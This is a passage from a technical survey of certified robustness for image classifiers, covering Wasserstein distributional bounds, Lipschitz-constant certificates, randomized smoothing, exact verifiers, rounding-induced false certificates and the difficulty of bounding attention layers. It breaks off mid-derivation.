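Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, describe the W1 adversary in terms of pointwise attacks. The adversary gives each image its own radius, with an average radius of at most ρ, and attacks the image within that radius. They prove that this matches the W1 worst case if the loss is continuous and the data distribution is spread smoothly over a bounded region. For a finite list of images, the W1 adversary can do slightly more because it can split an image's probability, for example by moving a tenth of it a distance of 1.0 and leaving the rest. If the image represents a kind of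 photograph that the classifier will see often, one in ten of those photographs changes.

### Average loss plus ρ times the Lipschitz constant

For a loss that is L-Lipschitz in the ground distance, the bound from the first section is

R(ρ) ≤ E_P₀[ℓ] + L·ρ.

To prove the bound, we use the optimal transport plan from P₀ to any distribution P within W1 distance ρ. This plan moves probability by an average distance of at most ρ. Moving probability from z to z′ raises the loss by at most L · d(z, z′), so the expected loss rises by at most L·ρ. The bound also holds for W2 and W∞, because their balls of radius ρ lie inside the W1 ball of the same radius.

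L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and it can be bounded using the network's Lipschitz constant. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. Its Euclidean length is at most √2, so L is at most √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant. For a 1-Lipschitz network, shifting the data distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 raises the average cross-entropy by at most about 0.14.

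Minimizing the right-hand side of the bound is ordinary training plus a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Researchers had used such penalties for other reasons, including better accuracy on new data. In the bound, the penalty's weight is the size of the distribution shift that the training guards against.

Cranko and colleagues prove that the bound is exact if the loss meets a continuity condition and is a convex function of the input, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For example, the linear classifier with gradient (2, −1, 2) and margin 0.6 on a three-pixel image has a logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), of 0.44 at that image. The loss has Lipschitz constant 3, so with ρ = 0.1 the bound is 0.44 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.74.

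A W∞ adversary can only lower the margin to 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.55. A W1 adversary can move 1% of the image's probability by a distance of 10. The margin there is −29.4 and the loss is 29.4, which raises the average loss to 0.73. Moving a smaller share farther brings the average arbitrarily close to 0.74, because the logistic loss approaches its steepest slope far on the wrong side of the boundary.

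Such distances are impossible for real images. Two three-pixel images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 1.73 apart, so the exact worst case for this classifier is below the bound when pixel values must stay in that range.

Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, compare the conditions under which the worst-case loss equals a penalized average loss. These include convexity and the loss attaining its Lipschitz constant at great distances, as the logistic loss does. They also treat higher-order Wasserstein distances. For linear regression with W2, the worst-case root mean square error equals the ordinary one plus ρ times the dual norm of the weights.

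A deep network's loss is not convex in the image, so the Lipschitz bound can be loose. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) give a one-dimensional example in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. The loss is |x| between −1 and 1 and rises half as fast outside that interval, and the only data point is at x = 2. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but a shift of ρ raises the loss by at most ρ/2. The steep part lies where the loss is lower, so an adversary gains nothing by moving the point there.

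Cranko and colleagues limit how large the gap can be by comparing the loss with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. If the two are close and equally steep, the bound is nearly exact. If the loss stays between 0 and 1 over the whole space, the envelope is flat, and their result guarantees only that the gap is at most L·ρ.

Le and colleagues obtain a lower bound for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. Such a network is linear on each of many regions, some of which extend to infinity. Let l be the fastest rate at which a wrong class's score can rise relative to the true class's score along a direction that stays in one region forever. Then the worst-case loss is at least the average loss plus l·ρ. If the network's steepest direction is one of these, the lower and upper bounds coincide. Finding l requires searching all the regions, which is impractical for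 a large network. They demonstrate matching bounds on a network with two inputs, two classes and a single layer of eight hidden units.

### A price on movement

Duality gives a second expression for the worst-case loss. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving a data point from z₀ to z, and let the budget ρ limit the average cost. Then

R(ρ) = the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of γ·ρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(z₀)],

where φ_γ(z₀) = the maximum over z of ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀).

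The number γ is a penalty per unit of transport cost. For each data point z₀, the adversary looks for the point z that maximizes the loss minus γ times the cost of moving from z₀ to z, and φ_γ(z₀) is that maximum. The right-hand side is an upper bound for every γ ≥ 0, because the loss at z is at most φ_γ(z₀) plus γ times the cost of moving there, and the average cost is at most ρ. If the cost is the distance and γ equals the Lipschitz constant L, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty. Then φ_γ equals ℓ, and the expression reduces to the average loss plus L·ρ.

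Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, build a training method on this expression. They use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, so a budget of 0.01 allows a root mean square movement of 0.1. Instead of fixing the budget, they fix the price γ and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a training image z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, take 15 gradient steps towards higher values of ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖².
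3. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss at the image reached.

The guarantee depends on step 2 finding the true maximum, which requires the gradient of the loss to be Lipschitz as well as the loss itself. A Lipschitz gradient limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards. Subtracting γ‖z − z₀‖² lowers the curvature by 2γ in every direction, so if the loss never curves upwards by more than 2γ, the difference is concave and has a single peak that gradient steps lead to.

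The method can fail on a loss with a kink, even if the loss has a small slope. Let ℓ(x) be x for positive x and −3x for negative x, with a data point at x₀ = 0.1 and γ = 2. Gradient steps from x₀ move right and stop at 0.35, where the penalized loss is 0.225. The true maximum is 0.825, at x = −0.65 on the other side of the kink. Raising γ doesn't remove the problem, because gradient steps from positive data points within 1/(2γ) of the kink still lead to the lower peak.

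ReLU networks have many such kinks, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the maximum for them is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. They replace ReLU with ELU, a smooth activation. The MaxMin activations in many 1-Lipschitz networks also have kinks, so those networks do not meet the condition either, but the simpler bound with L·ρ applies to them directly.

For smooth networks they obtain a certificate of the form

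R(ρ) ≤ γ·ρ + (the average of φ_γ over the training images) + (a term for sampling error),

which holds with high probability for the distribution that the training images came from. The first two terms are exact for the training images if ρ equals the average squared movement that the training adversary produced. At other budgets the certificate remains valid but is looser. The third term shrinks as the training set grows, but Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for practical use where security matters. One can avoid it by applying the duality formula to a set of test images, at the price of a guarantee for shifts of that set only.

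On MNIST, their networks kept at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed images. They withstood small attacks better than networks trained with three standard kinds of adversarial training, but did worse against large ones. Allowing larger perturbations means using a smaller penalty weight, and below a certain weight the penalized loss is no longer concave and the method becomes a heuristic like the others. Even at the weight used in training, the penalized loss was concave at only 98% of the training images.

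### Errors instead of loss

The loss is a stand-in for the error rate, which is usually what matters, and the two can rank classifiers differently. In the three-pixel example, the worst-case loss at ρ = 0.1 is 0.74, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Multiplying the score by 10 changes no prediction but raises the worst-case loss to 3.0. A classifier that scores both classes equally on every image cannot tell them apart, yet it has the lowest worst-case loss of the three, because its loss is log 2, or 0.69, and no shift can raise it.

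The classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If many images lie almost on the boundary, a tiny shift can turn them all into errors. Bounding the worst-case error therefore requires knowing how far the images are from the boundary, and certified radii give a lower bound on that distance.

Suppose there are N equally likely images. Let r_i be the certified radius of image i, or zero if the classifier already gets it wrong. To turn a share η_i of image i into errors, an adversary has to move that share by at least r_i. In W1, the total error is therefore at most

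the maximum of (1/N) Σ η_i, subject to (1/N) Σ η_i · r_i ≤ ρ and 0 ≤ η_i ≤ 1.

The adversary's best plan is to attack images in order of increasing radius r_i until the budget runs out. For W2, r_i² replaces r_i and ρ² replaces ρ. For W∞, the bound is the share of images with radius at most ρ.

If every image has a certified radius of 0.25 and the budget is 0.05, a W1 adversary can move 0.05 / 0.25 = 20% of the images to the boundary. In W2 the share is 0.2² = 4%. A W∞ adversary cannot change any predictions, because it can move each image by at most 0.05. The same certificates guarantee an accuracy of 80%, 96% or 100%, depending only on the order of the Wasserstein distance.

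When the radii are unequal, the images near the boundary matter most. If ten images have radii 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a mean movement of 0.05 allows a total movement of 0.5. The first image is already misclassified. Moving the next two to the boundary uses 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is enough to move two thirds of the probability mass on the image with radius 0.3. The error can reach 37%, although the average radius is 0.45.

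The same calculation works with published certified accuracies. LipNeXt certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.14 and 68.6% at 0.28. At ρ = 0.05 in W1, the worst case is as follows:

- 18.3% of images have no certificate at 0.14, so we have to assume that they cost nothing.
- The next 13.1% cost at least 0.14 each, which uses 0.018 of the budget.
- The remaining 0.032 pays for another 11.2%, at 0.28 each.

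At least 57.4% of the predictions therefore stay correct, compared with at least 81.7% if every image may move by 0.05. Using radii at finer intervals would raise the 57.4% bound, since many of the images treated as having no certificate must have one.

### One noisy copy per image

Kumar and colleagues bound the worst-case error without certifying individual images. Their classifier adds random noise to the input once and returns the base network's answer for that noisy copy, without taking a vote over many copies. Its accuracy at an image is the probability that the base network classifies a noisy copy correctly. This probability varies gradually as the image changes, even though the base network's answer switches abruptly.

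With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the noisy copies of two images at Euclidean distance t overlap so much that no event can differ in probability between them by more than

ψ(t) = 2Φ(t / 2σ) − 1.

The function ψ is concave (it rises more and more slowly), so the average of ψ over many movements is at most ψ of the average movement. If the data distribution shifts by ρ in W1, accuracy therefore falls by at most ψ(ρ), for any base network and any way the adversary divides the budget.

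With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.05 lowers accuracy by at most 4.0 percentage points, and a shift of 0.1 by at most 8.0. For small shifts, ψ(ρ) is almost exactly ρ / (σ√(2π)), the Lipschitz constant of smoothed vote shares times the budget. The method is a Lipschitz bound that works because noise makes the expected error change gradually with the input instead of jumping. Its weakness is a lower starting accuracy than ordinary smoothing, because it doesn't use a vote to average out the noise.

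A certificate for the whole distribution also takes little computation. Kumar and colleagues computed one from 100,000 noisy images in about 25 seconds, with 99.9% confidence. Ordinary smoothing can need that many noisy copies to certify a single image.

To compare their certificates with a real attack, they built an adversary that looks for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes each image's predicted class. To use its budget strategically, the adversary leaves an image unchanged if that perturbation would exceed a chosen threshold. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was well above the accuracy of an undefended network under this attack.

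The method also works with distances other than Euclidean. Kumar and colleagues apply it to changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, which can be plainly visible and are very large in Euclidean distance. For these changes, the noise is a random change of the same kind, and the ground distance is the size of the change.

Their best figures on CIFAR-10 are 87.9% accuracy under any hue shift and 87.1% under any rescaling of the colour channels. For the hue result, each noisy copy has its hue rotated by a uniformly random angle, so an image and its hue-shifted version produce the same distribution of noisy copies. For the colour result, the classifier sees one randomly chosen channel at a standard brightness. Both figures hold at every budget because these changes don't affect the classifier's output. The figures therefore don't depend on the Wasserstein distance, and a pointwise guarantee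 would give the same ones.

The theorem also applies when the training data is altered and the test data is not. Some people want to alter their photographs slightly before publishing them, so that a network trained on them performs well on the altered photographs but badly on ordinary ones. If the alterations average at most ρ, a network that uses enough noise prevents a large gap, because its accuracy on ordinary photographs is within ψ(ρ) of its accuracy on altered ones.

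### Attacks with an average budget

When ρ is small, the gradient of the loss gives a good estimate of the worst case:

R(ρ) ≈ E_P₀[ℓ] + ρ · (E_P₀[‖∇ℓ‖^q])^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Chu attributes this estimate to several groups, including Bai and colleagues (2023). Suppose the data consist of two images, and the loss gradient has length 3 at one and 1 at the other. For W∞, q is 1 and the slope is the mean length, 2. The slope is the root mean square, 2.24, for W2 and the maximum, 3, for W1. A budget of 0.1 therefore raises the average loss by about 0.20, 0.22 or 0.30, respectively.

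The formula also gives the best way for an attacker to divide the budget. In W2 the best movements are proportional to the gradients, so the first image should move by 0.134 and the second by 0.045. In W1 the whole budget should go to the first image. Training on images perturbed in these proportions would extend adversarial training to the distributional model. But the estimate is not a certificate, because it becomes exact only as ρ approaches zero and can be too low at any positive budget.

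Le and colleagues designed attacks that use the wider range of perturbations that a W1 ball allows. A standard attack moves each of N images to the edge of its own ball, while theirs can spread the probability over 2N points, some much further away. A second version also adapts how much of the budget each image receives. They report that these attacks consistently found stronger adversarial examples than leading pointwise attacks.

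The paper concludes from this that the usual benchmarks, such as RobustBench, significantly overestimate robustness. That criticism is fair only if the benchmark's radius is meant to limit the average perturbation, but RobustBench measures accuracy when each image may move by at most ε. In the example where every radius is 0.25, accuracy at 0.05 is correctly given as 100% under RobustBench's rule and 80% under the W1 rule.

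### Replacing the straight line with a curve

The bound with L·ρ assumes that the loss can keep rising at its steepest rate however far an image moves. Chu replaces the straight line with a curve. Let Δ(t) be the most that the loss can rise at any of the data points when that point moves by at most t, and let C be the lowest concave function that is never below Δ. Then

R(ρ) ≤ E_P₀[ℓ] + C(ρ) for W1.

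The proof is Kumar and colleagues' averaging step with C in place of ψ. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, C(ρ) is at most L·ρ, so the new bound is never worse than the old one.

It also covers losses with no finite Lipschitz constant. The square root of the prediction error is infinitely steep at zero, but it is concave, so C(ρ) is finite. For the classification error, which also has no finite Lipschitz constant, Δ(t) is 0 up to the smallest radius among the correctly classified images and 1 beyond it, so C(ρ) is ρ divided by that radius, up to a maximum of 1. When every radius is 0.25, this gives the same 20% as before. For the ten images with radii from 0 to 0.9, it adds 0.05 / 0.1 = 50% to the existing 10% error, for a total of 60%, compared with 37% from the calculation with all the radii. The bound is looser because C(ρ) depends only on the smallest radius among the correctly classified images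 and so uses less of the information in the certificates.

Computing C for a deep network is usually intractable, so Chu builds an upper bound layer by layer. How much this improves on the Lipschitz bound depends on the type of layer. A sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has Lipschitz constant 1/4. If its input moves by 10, the Lipschitz bound on the change in output is 2.5 and the new bound is 0.99. The bounds are 1.0 and 0.76 for a movement of 4, and 0.25 and 0.245 for a movement of 1. For linear layers, ReLU and cross-entropy there is no improvement, so for a network made only of these, the layer-by-layer bound equals the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

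Chu tested the method on a small network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from map coordinates. The network had two layers of 16 tanh units. The new bound was tighter than the Lipschitz bound for all budgets up to 0.001. The gradient estimate was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It is not yet known whether the curve helps for a large image classifier.

### Nothing about a single image

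With 10,000 test images and a W1 budget of 0.05, an adversary can move the images a total distance of 500. No two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart, so the adversary could replace nine of the images with any others. Kumar and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the classifier's overall accuracy, not the stability of any one prediction.

The errors can also fall on one group. Suppose 5% of the images show a particular kind of patient, and each has a certified radius of 0.25. Flipping the predictions for all of them uses 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, a quarter of a budget of 0.05. The classifier would then be wrong about every one of these patients, though its overall accuracy could still be 95%.

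The budget is also hard to choose. Ideally, the ball around the observed images would contain the distribution they came from. Chu cites the standard result that, in high dimensions, the distance between the sample and that distribution shrinks only like N^(−1/n) for N images with n pixel values. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, N^(−1/n) is 0.996, and ten times as many images would reduce it by less than 0.001. A budget of 0.05 may therefore be far too small to cover even the distance between the sample and its source. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by centring the ball on the true distribution and accounting for the sampling error separately.

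Defenders of the approach reply that a fixed limit for every image is the less realistic assumption. A real attacker need not stop at ε if a change of 1.1ε would alter the image's classification, and fog does not affect all photographs equally. Kumar and colleagues consider it an advantage that their adversary can choose how much to change each image. The average is also the right quantity to bound for a company that bears the total cost of many small errors, and guarding each image against its worst case may sacrifice accuracy for protection the company does not need.

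That argument is weaker when a single error can be disastrous, as with a misread stop sign. A certified radius for the image in front of the camera is then more useful than a bound on the average error. A list of certified radii also gives a bound on worst-case error for every budget and every order of the Wasserstein distance, but a bound on the average error does not give a radius for any individual image.

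## Is a Lipschitz bound necessary, and is it enough?

Most of the certificates described so far rely on a Lipschitz bound. A robust classifier must have one in a weak sense, for both Euclidean and pixel-mass perturbations. For any classifier and any distance d, let the true robustness radius r(x) be the distance from the input x to the nearest input that gets a different answer.

### The distance to the boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score

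Suppose there are two classes, A and B. Define a score s(x) that equals r(x) when the classifier answers A and −r(x) when it answers B. The sign of s reproduces the classifier's decisions, and s is 1-Lipschitz in d. To see why, compare two inputs x and x′:

- If they are in the same class, one way to leave that class from x is to go to x′ first and then take the shortest way out. So r(x) ≤ d(x, x′) + r(x′), and the same holds with x and x′ swapped.
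- If they are in different classes, their scores differ by r(x) + r(x′). A shortest path from x to x′ crosses the decision boundary at some point z, so r(x) ≤ d(x, z) and r(x′) ≤ d(z, x′). Lengths along a shortest path add up, so r(x) + r(x′) ≤ d(x, x′).

The argument for different classes needs a shortest path of valid inputs. A straight line works in the Euclidean model, and it works in the pixel-mass model because the blend x + t(x′ − x) has the same total brightness as x and, by duality, lies at a W1 distance of t · W1(x, x′) from x. Text under an edit distance has no such paths. If two texts one edit apart are in different classes, the score jumps by 2 over a distance of 1, so the Lipschitz constant can be as large as 2.

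With more than two classes, let the score of class j be the distance from x to the nearest input outside class j, or zero if x is not in class j. The score of the predicted class then exceeds every other score by exactly r(x), and the difference between any two scores is 1-Lipschitz.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues prove the Euclidean result for two classes in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022). The score s is called the signed distance, and its certificates are exact. For the linear classifier with gradient (2, −1, 2) and margin 0.6, the signed distance is the original score divided by the gradient's length, 3, which gives the true radius of 0.20. Brau and colleagues describe networks that approximate a signed distance by keeping the gradient's length at 1.

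Together with the usual certificate, this result implies that a classifier withstands every change smaller than r at x if and only if some 1-Lipschitz score makes the same decisions and has a margin of at least r at x.

However, the network may compute a different score from the signed distance. For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number x, and its score is √x for positive x and −√|x| for negative x. The score's slope is infinite at zero, so the score has no Lipschitz constant, yet the decision at x = 4 has a true radius of 4. A fragile classifier also has a signed distance, but its values are tiny near the data. Computing the signed distance also requires knowing the distance to the decision boundary, which is what a certificate is supposed to establish.

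A 1-Lipschitz constraint limits how steep the score is but not the shape of the boundary. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit the signed distance to a snowflake-shaped, almost fractal boundary. They trained another to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. But according to Brau and colleagues, proofs that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function cover only networks with a single output, so the case of many classes remains open.

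### Certificates that never use a Lipschitz constant

A certificate must bound how far the scores can move within one ball, which does not require a Lipschitz bound. Interval propagation, which fails when perturbations move pixel mass, computes the needed bound directly. If the input intervals to a linear layer Wx + b have centres c and half-widths h, the output intervals have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval.

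The linear score difference is 0.6 for the image (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the score difference can change by at most (2 + 1 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.5. It stays between 0.1 and 1.1, which certifies the prediction at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. The method would still work if the next unit jumped from 0 to 1 when its input became positive. Such a unit has no Lipschitz constant, but it outputs 1 throughout this interval.

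Computing a separate interval for each unit gives loose bounds, because it leaves out how the units depend on each other. If one unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, their sum is 2x₁. When each pixel varies by 0.1 either way, the sum varies by 0.2, but the intervals allow 0.4. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Intervals also require enclosing a Euclidean ball in a box, and for a CIFAR-10 image the corners of that box are 55 times as far from the image as the surface of the ball.

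A complete verifier avoids these errors by examining the network exactly. It either proves that no adversarial example exists in the ball or finds one, so running it at different radii would, in principle, find r(x) to any desired precision. However, each ReLU unit whose input can have either sign creates two cases, so 50 such units create up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. Good solvers rule out many combinations at once, but Brau and colleagues cite a proof that this verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

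Most verifiers trade some precision for speed. DeepPoly, for example, bounds each unit by linear functions of earlier units, so terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bounds. Murray compared DeepPoly with Lipschitz certificates on five fully connected networks. The table gives certified robust accuracies, assuming the networks run in exact arithmetic. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, used here with two different sets of classes.

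| Network | Euclidean radius | Global Lipschitz constant | DeepPoly, on a smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 41.3% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 54.5% |

DeepPoly had the easier task, because it certified only a box that fits inside each Euclidean ball. But all five networks had been trained to have small global Lipschitz constants, which favours the Lipschitz method. The difference in speed is clearer. Murray's Lipschitz certifier first needed at most 91 seconds of calculation per network, then took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor. DeepPoly took 104 to 631 milliseconds per image on a graphics card.

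In the CIFAR-10 row, counting misclassified images, the global constant certified 46.1% of the test set, and attacks succeeded on at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% had neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example, which Murray takes as a sign that the constant is too pessimistic.

### Local bounds, and what remains of the requirement

Local Lipschitz bounds, like those of Hein and Andriushchenko, can certify much larger radii than global ones. Suppose a score difference is 1.0 at the input, falls with slope 1 up to distance 0.9, and then falls with slope 10. The true radius is 0.91. The global constant of 10 gives a certified radius of 0.1, while a local bound of 1 that holds up to distance 0.9 gives a certified radius of 0.9.

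A local bound is hard to prove. Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip, which identifies the ReLU units that could switch on or off inside the ball and bounds the gradient accordingly. Mixed-integer methods find the exact local constant, but only for small networks. CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues, samples gradients near the input and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest. This estimate can be too low, so it does not provide a certificate. All of these methods need a new calculation for each input, whereas a global constant needs only one per network.

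A robust classifier always has some 1-Lipschitz score, but its own network need not have a Lipschitz constant that is small, known or even finite. A certificate doesn't require such a constant either, but in practice a certificate that covers any input and any radius after a single run of the network needs a known global constant. Randomized smoothing also relies on a known constant, which comes from the added noise.

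### A finite constant and a useless radius

Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant L. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing the network's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz but leaves its decisions and weaknesses unchanged.

Brau and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks. The standard one, a ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the margin's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2 / 0.07, or about 146. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × √2, or about 0.34. That is about a thirtieth of the ResNet's margin.

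Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard, but even the exact constant could not have certified the ResNet beyond 0.07 on this image, because an adversarial example exists at that distance. A better estimate of L can bring the certified radius closer to the true distance to the decision boundary, but moving the boundary requires training the network differently.

Béthune and colleagues prove that an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit as its cross-entropy on the training data approaches zero. With two classes, a loss of 0.001 on each image requires a score of about 6.9 for an image in one class and −6.9 for an image in the other. If the two images are 5 apart, the score must have an average slope of at least 2.8 between them. Reducing the loss to 0.00001 raises that slope to 4.6.

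This growth would be harmless if the slope stayed even, because the margins grow too. But the loss depends only on the scores at the training images, so it is the same whether the score rises steadily over the distance of 5 or jumps within 0.1 of one image.

Large certificates alone are not a sensible goal either. Béthune and colleagues consider the 1-Lipschitz score that maximizes the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative when the prediction is wrong. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the largest possible total over the two classes is the W1 distance between their distributions, with Euclidean ground distance. But a score that achieves this maximum can be wrong on almost half the data. For example, if two classes alternate along a line, the best score by this measure can have a constant slope, so it changes sign only once.

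### Attention

An attention layer in a transformer replaces each element of its input, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. For an image, the tokens are usually small square patches. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the standard layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

Three tokens that are single numbers are enough to show this. Let them be 0, a and −a, set all the layer's trained weights to 1, and weight each token by e raised to its product with the first token. The first token is 0, so all three weights are equal and its new value is 0. If the first token increases by a small amount t, the weights shift towards a, and its new value becomes about

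t · (1 + 2a²) / 3.

The change is t for a = 1, 67t for a = 10 and about 6,667t for a = 100, and no constant multiple of t bounds it for every a.

If the inputs are bounded, the layer does have a finite constant, but the known bounds are large. With 197 tokens, a common number in vision transformers, and relevant weight norms of 1, one bound quoted by Luo and colleagues is 54 for inputs of norm up to 1 and about 4,900 for inputs of norm up to 10. Multiplying the smaller figure over twelve layers gives more than 10²⁰, while the bound for a stack of orthogonal layers stays at 1.

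Researchers have replaced the products with quantities that are easier to control. Using the squared distance between tokens makes the bound independent of the input's magnitude, but the bound still grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n · log n. For 197 tokens and twelve attention heads of the usual size, again with weight norms of 1, it is about 80 per layer.

LipsFormer, a 2023 design, rescales the vectors that enter the products to length 1, but its attention bound still grows as n². It also has to replace layer normalization, which divides a token's entries by their standard deviation and so can magnify a small change a hundredfold if that deviation is 0.01. Its skip connections compute x + αg(x), with α starting between 0.1 and 0.2. Even if α stayed at 0.1 and g were 1-Lipschitz, 24 blocks would have a combined bound of about 10.

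As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stabilizing training. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt for this reason but kept other design ideas from the transformer era.

Their statement concerns certificates from the network's own Lipschitz constant, since smoothing can certify a transformer as it can any other classifier. A related method adds noise inside the network. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that this works when the noise is added just after the linear layer that turns patches into tokens. When the noise was added after an attention block, accuracy stayed the same at every noise level and the method certified nothing. The certificate depends on how far a change in the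 input can move the signal before the noise is added, and attention does not bound that distance. Training can presumably also enlarge the signal until the noise has little effect.

Another way around the problem is to estimate the constant, but the guarantee then holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the true value. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) distinguishes these conditional certificates from full ones, which require a known global constant. Its results for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, are conditional.

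### Constants that come out too small

Even for a network without attention, the computed Lipschitz constant can be wrong. Many certifiers compute spectral norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early therefore gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

Suppose power iteration is used to estimate the spectral norm of a layer with singular values 1 and 0.9, and the starting vector has equal components in the two singular directions. After five steps, the estimate is 0.990, while the true norm is 1. With twenty such layers, the product of the estimates is 19% too small, which inflates every certified radius by 23%. More steps reduce the error, but even if the estimate stops changing, that doesn't prove it is an upper bound.

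Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. After k steps, the bound is the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, with the square root taken k more times. In the example, the bound starts at 1.35 and falls to 1.13, 1.05 and 1.01. After five steps it is 1.00002, and it never drops below 1.

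In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found more direct errors in the published code of Leino and colleagues. One bug affected networks with small weights. The team trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This leaves the network's outputs and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the program computed a tiny constant and reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at Euclidean radius 1.58. The team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

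Another bug gave a certificate at every radius to any input whose class scores were all equal, although a tie has no margin. Rounding caused a third error, in which very small weights produced a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs of what the code does. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, so neither bugs nor rounding errors in it can produce a false certificate. But the proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, and real networks do not.

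### Rounding in the network

A network run in floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of each operation. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round differently, which changes the output by a fixed amount. The function the computer evaluates is therefore not Lipschitz, and increasing the constant would not fix the certificate.

Murray searched for false certificates from the verified certifier and, on normally trained networks in the common 32-bit format, found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At standard radii, Murray found no certified test image with an adversarial example.

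Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

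The remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. For each rival class, the margin must satisfy

margin > L_j · ε + E_centre + E_ball,

where E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E_ball bounds it at every input in the ball. Both come from following the largest possible error through the layers. The new check rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the program that carries out the check has no such proof.

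The allowance reduces certified robust accuracy from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. It grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are large relative to the radius. An EMNIST network with the same architecture lost less than one percentage point. Running the network once more in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual error raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%.

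DeepPoly can also allow for rounding, since it does not need the computed function to be Lipschitz, but its allowances build up faster. Allowing for rounding cut its certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray's setup accounted for less rounding than actually occurs.

Neither method certified any image in 16-bit arithmetic. This matters for the largest certified networks because LipNeXt uses reduced precision to save computation. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Murray tested only fully connected networks and left skip connections and reduced-precision hardware to future work.

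## Does protection in the Euclidean ball carry over to moved pixel mass?

Every Euclidean certificate also protects against some movement of pixel mass, because moving a little mass changes an image only a little in Euclidean distance. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best Euclidean certificates cover about as much movement as the certificates designed for it, although both amounts are small.

### From a Euclidean radius to a Wasserstein radius

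Take images with a total brightness of 1, and suppose that distinct pixels are at least 1 apart, as they are under both the city-block and the straight-line distance. Moving an amount t from pixel i to pixel j lowers one pixel by t and raises another by t, which is a Euclidean change of √2 · t. The same move costs at least t in W1. A transport plan is a list of such moves, and their combined Euclidean size is at most the sum of their separate sizes. For the cheapest plan Π, this gives

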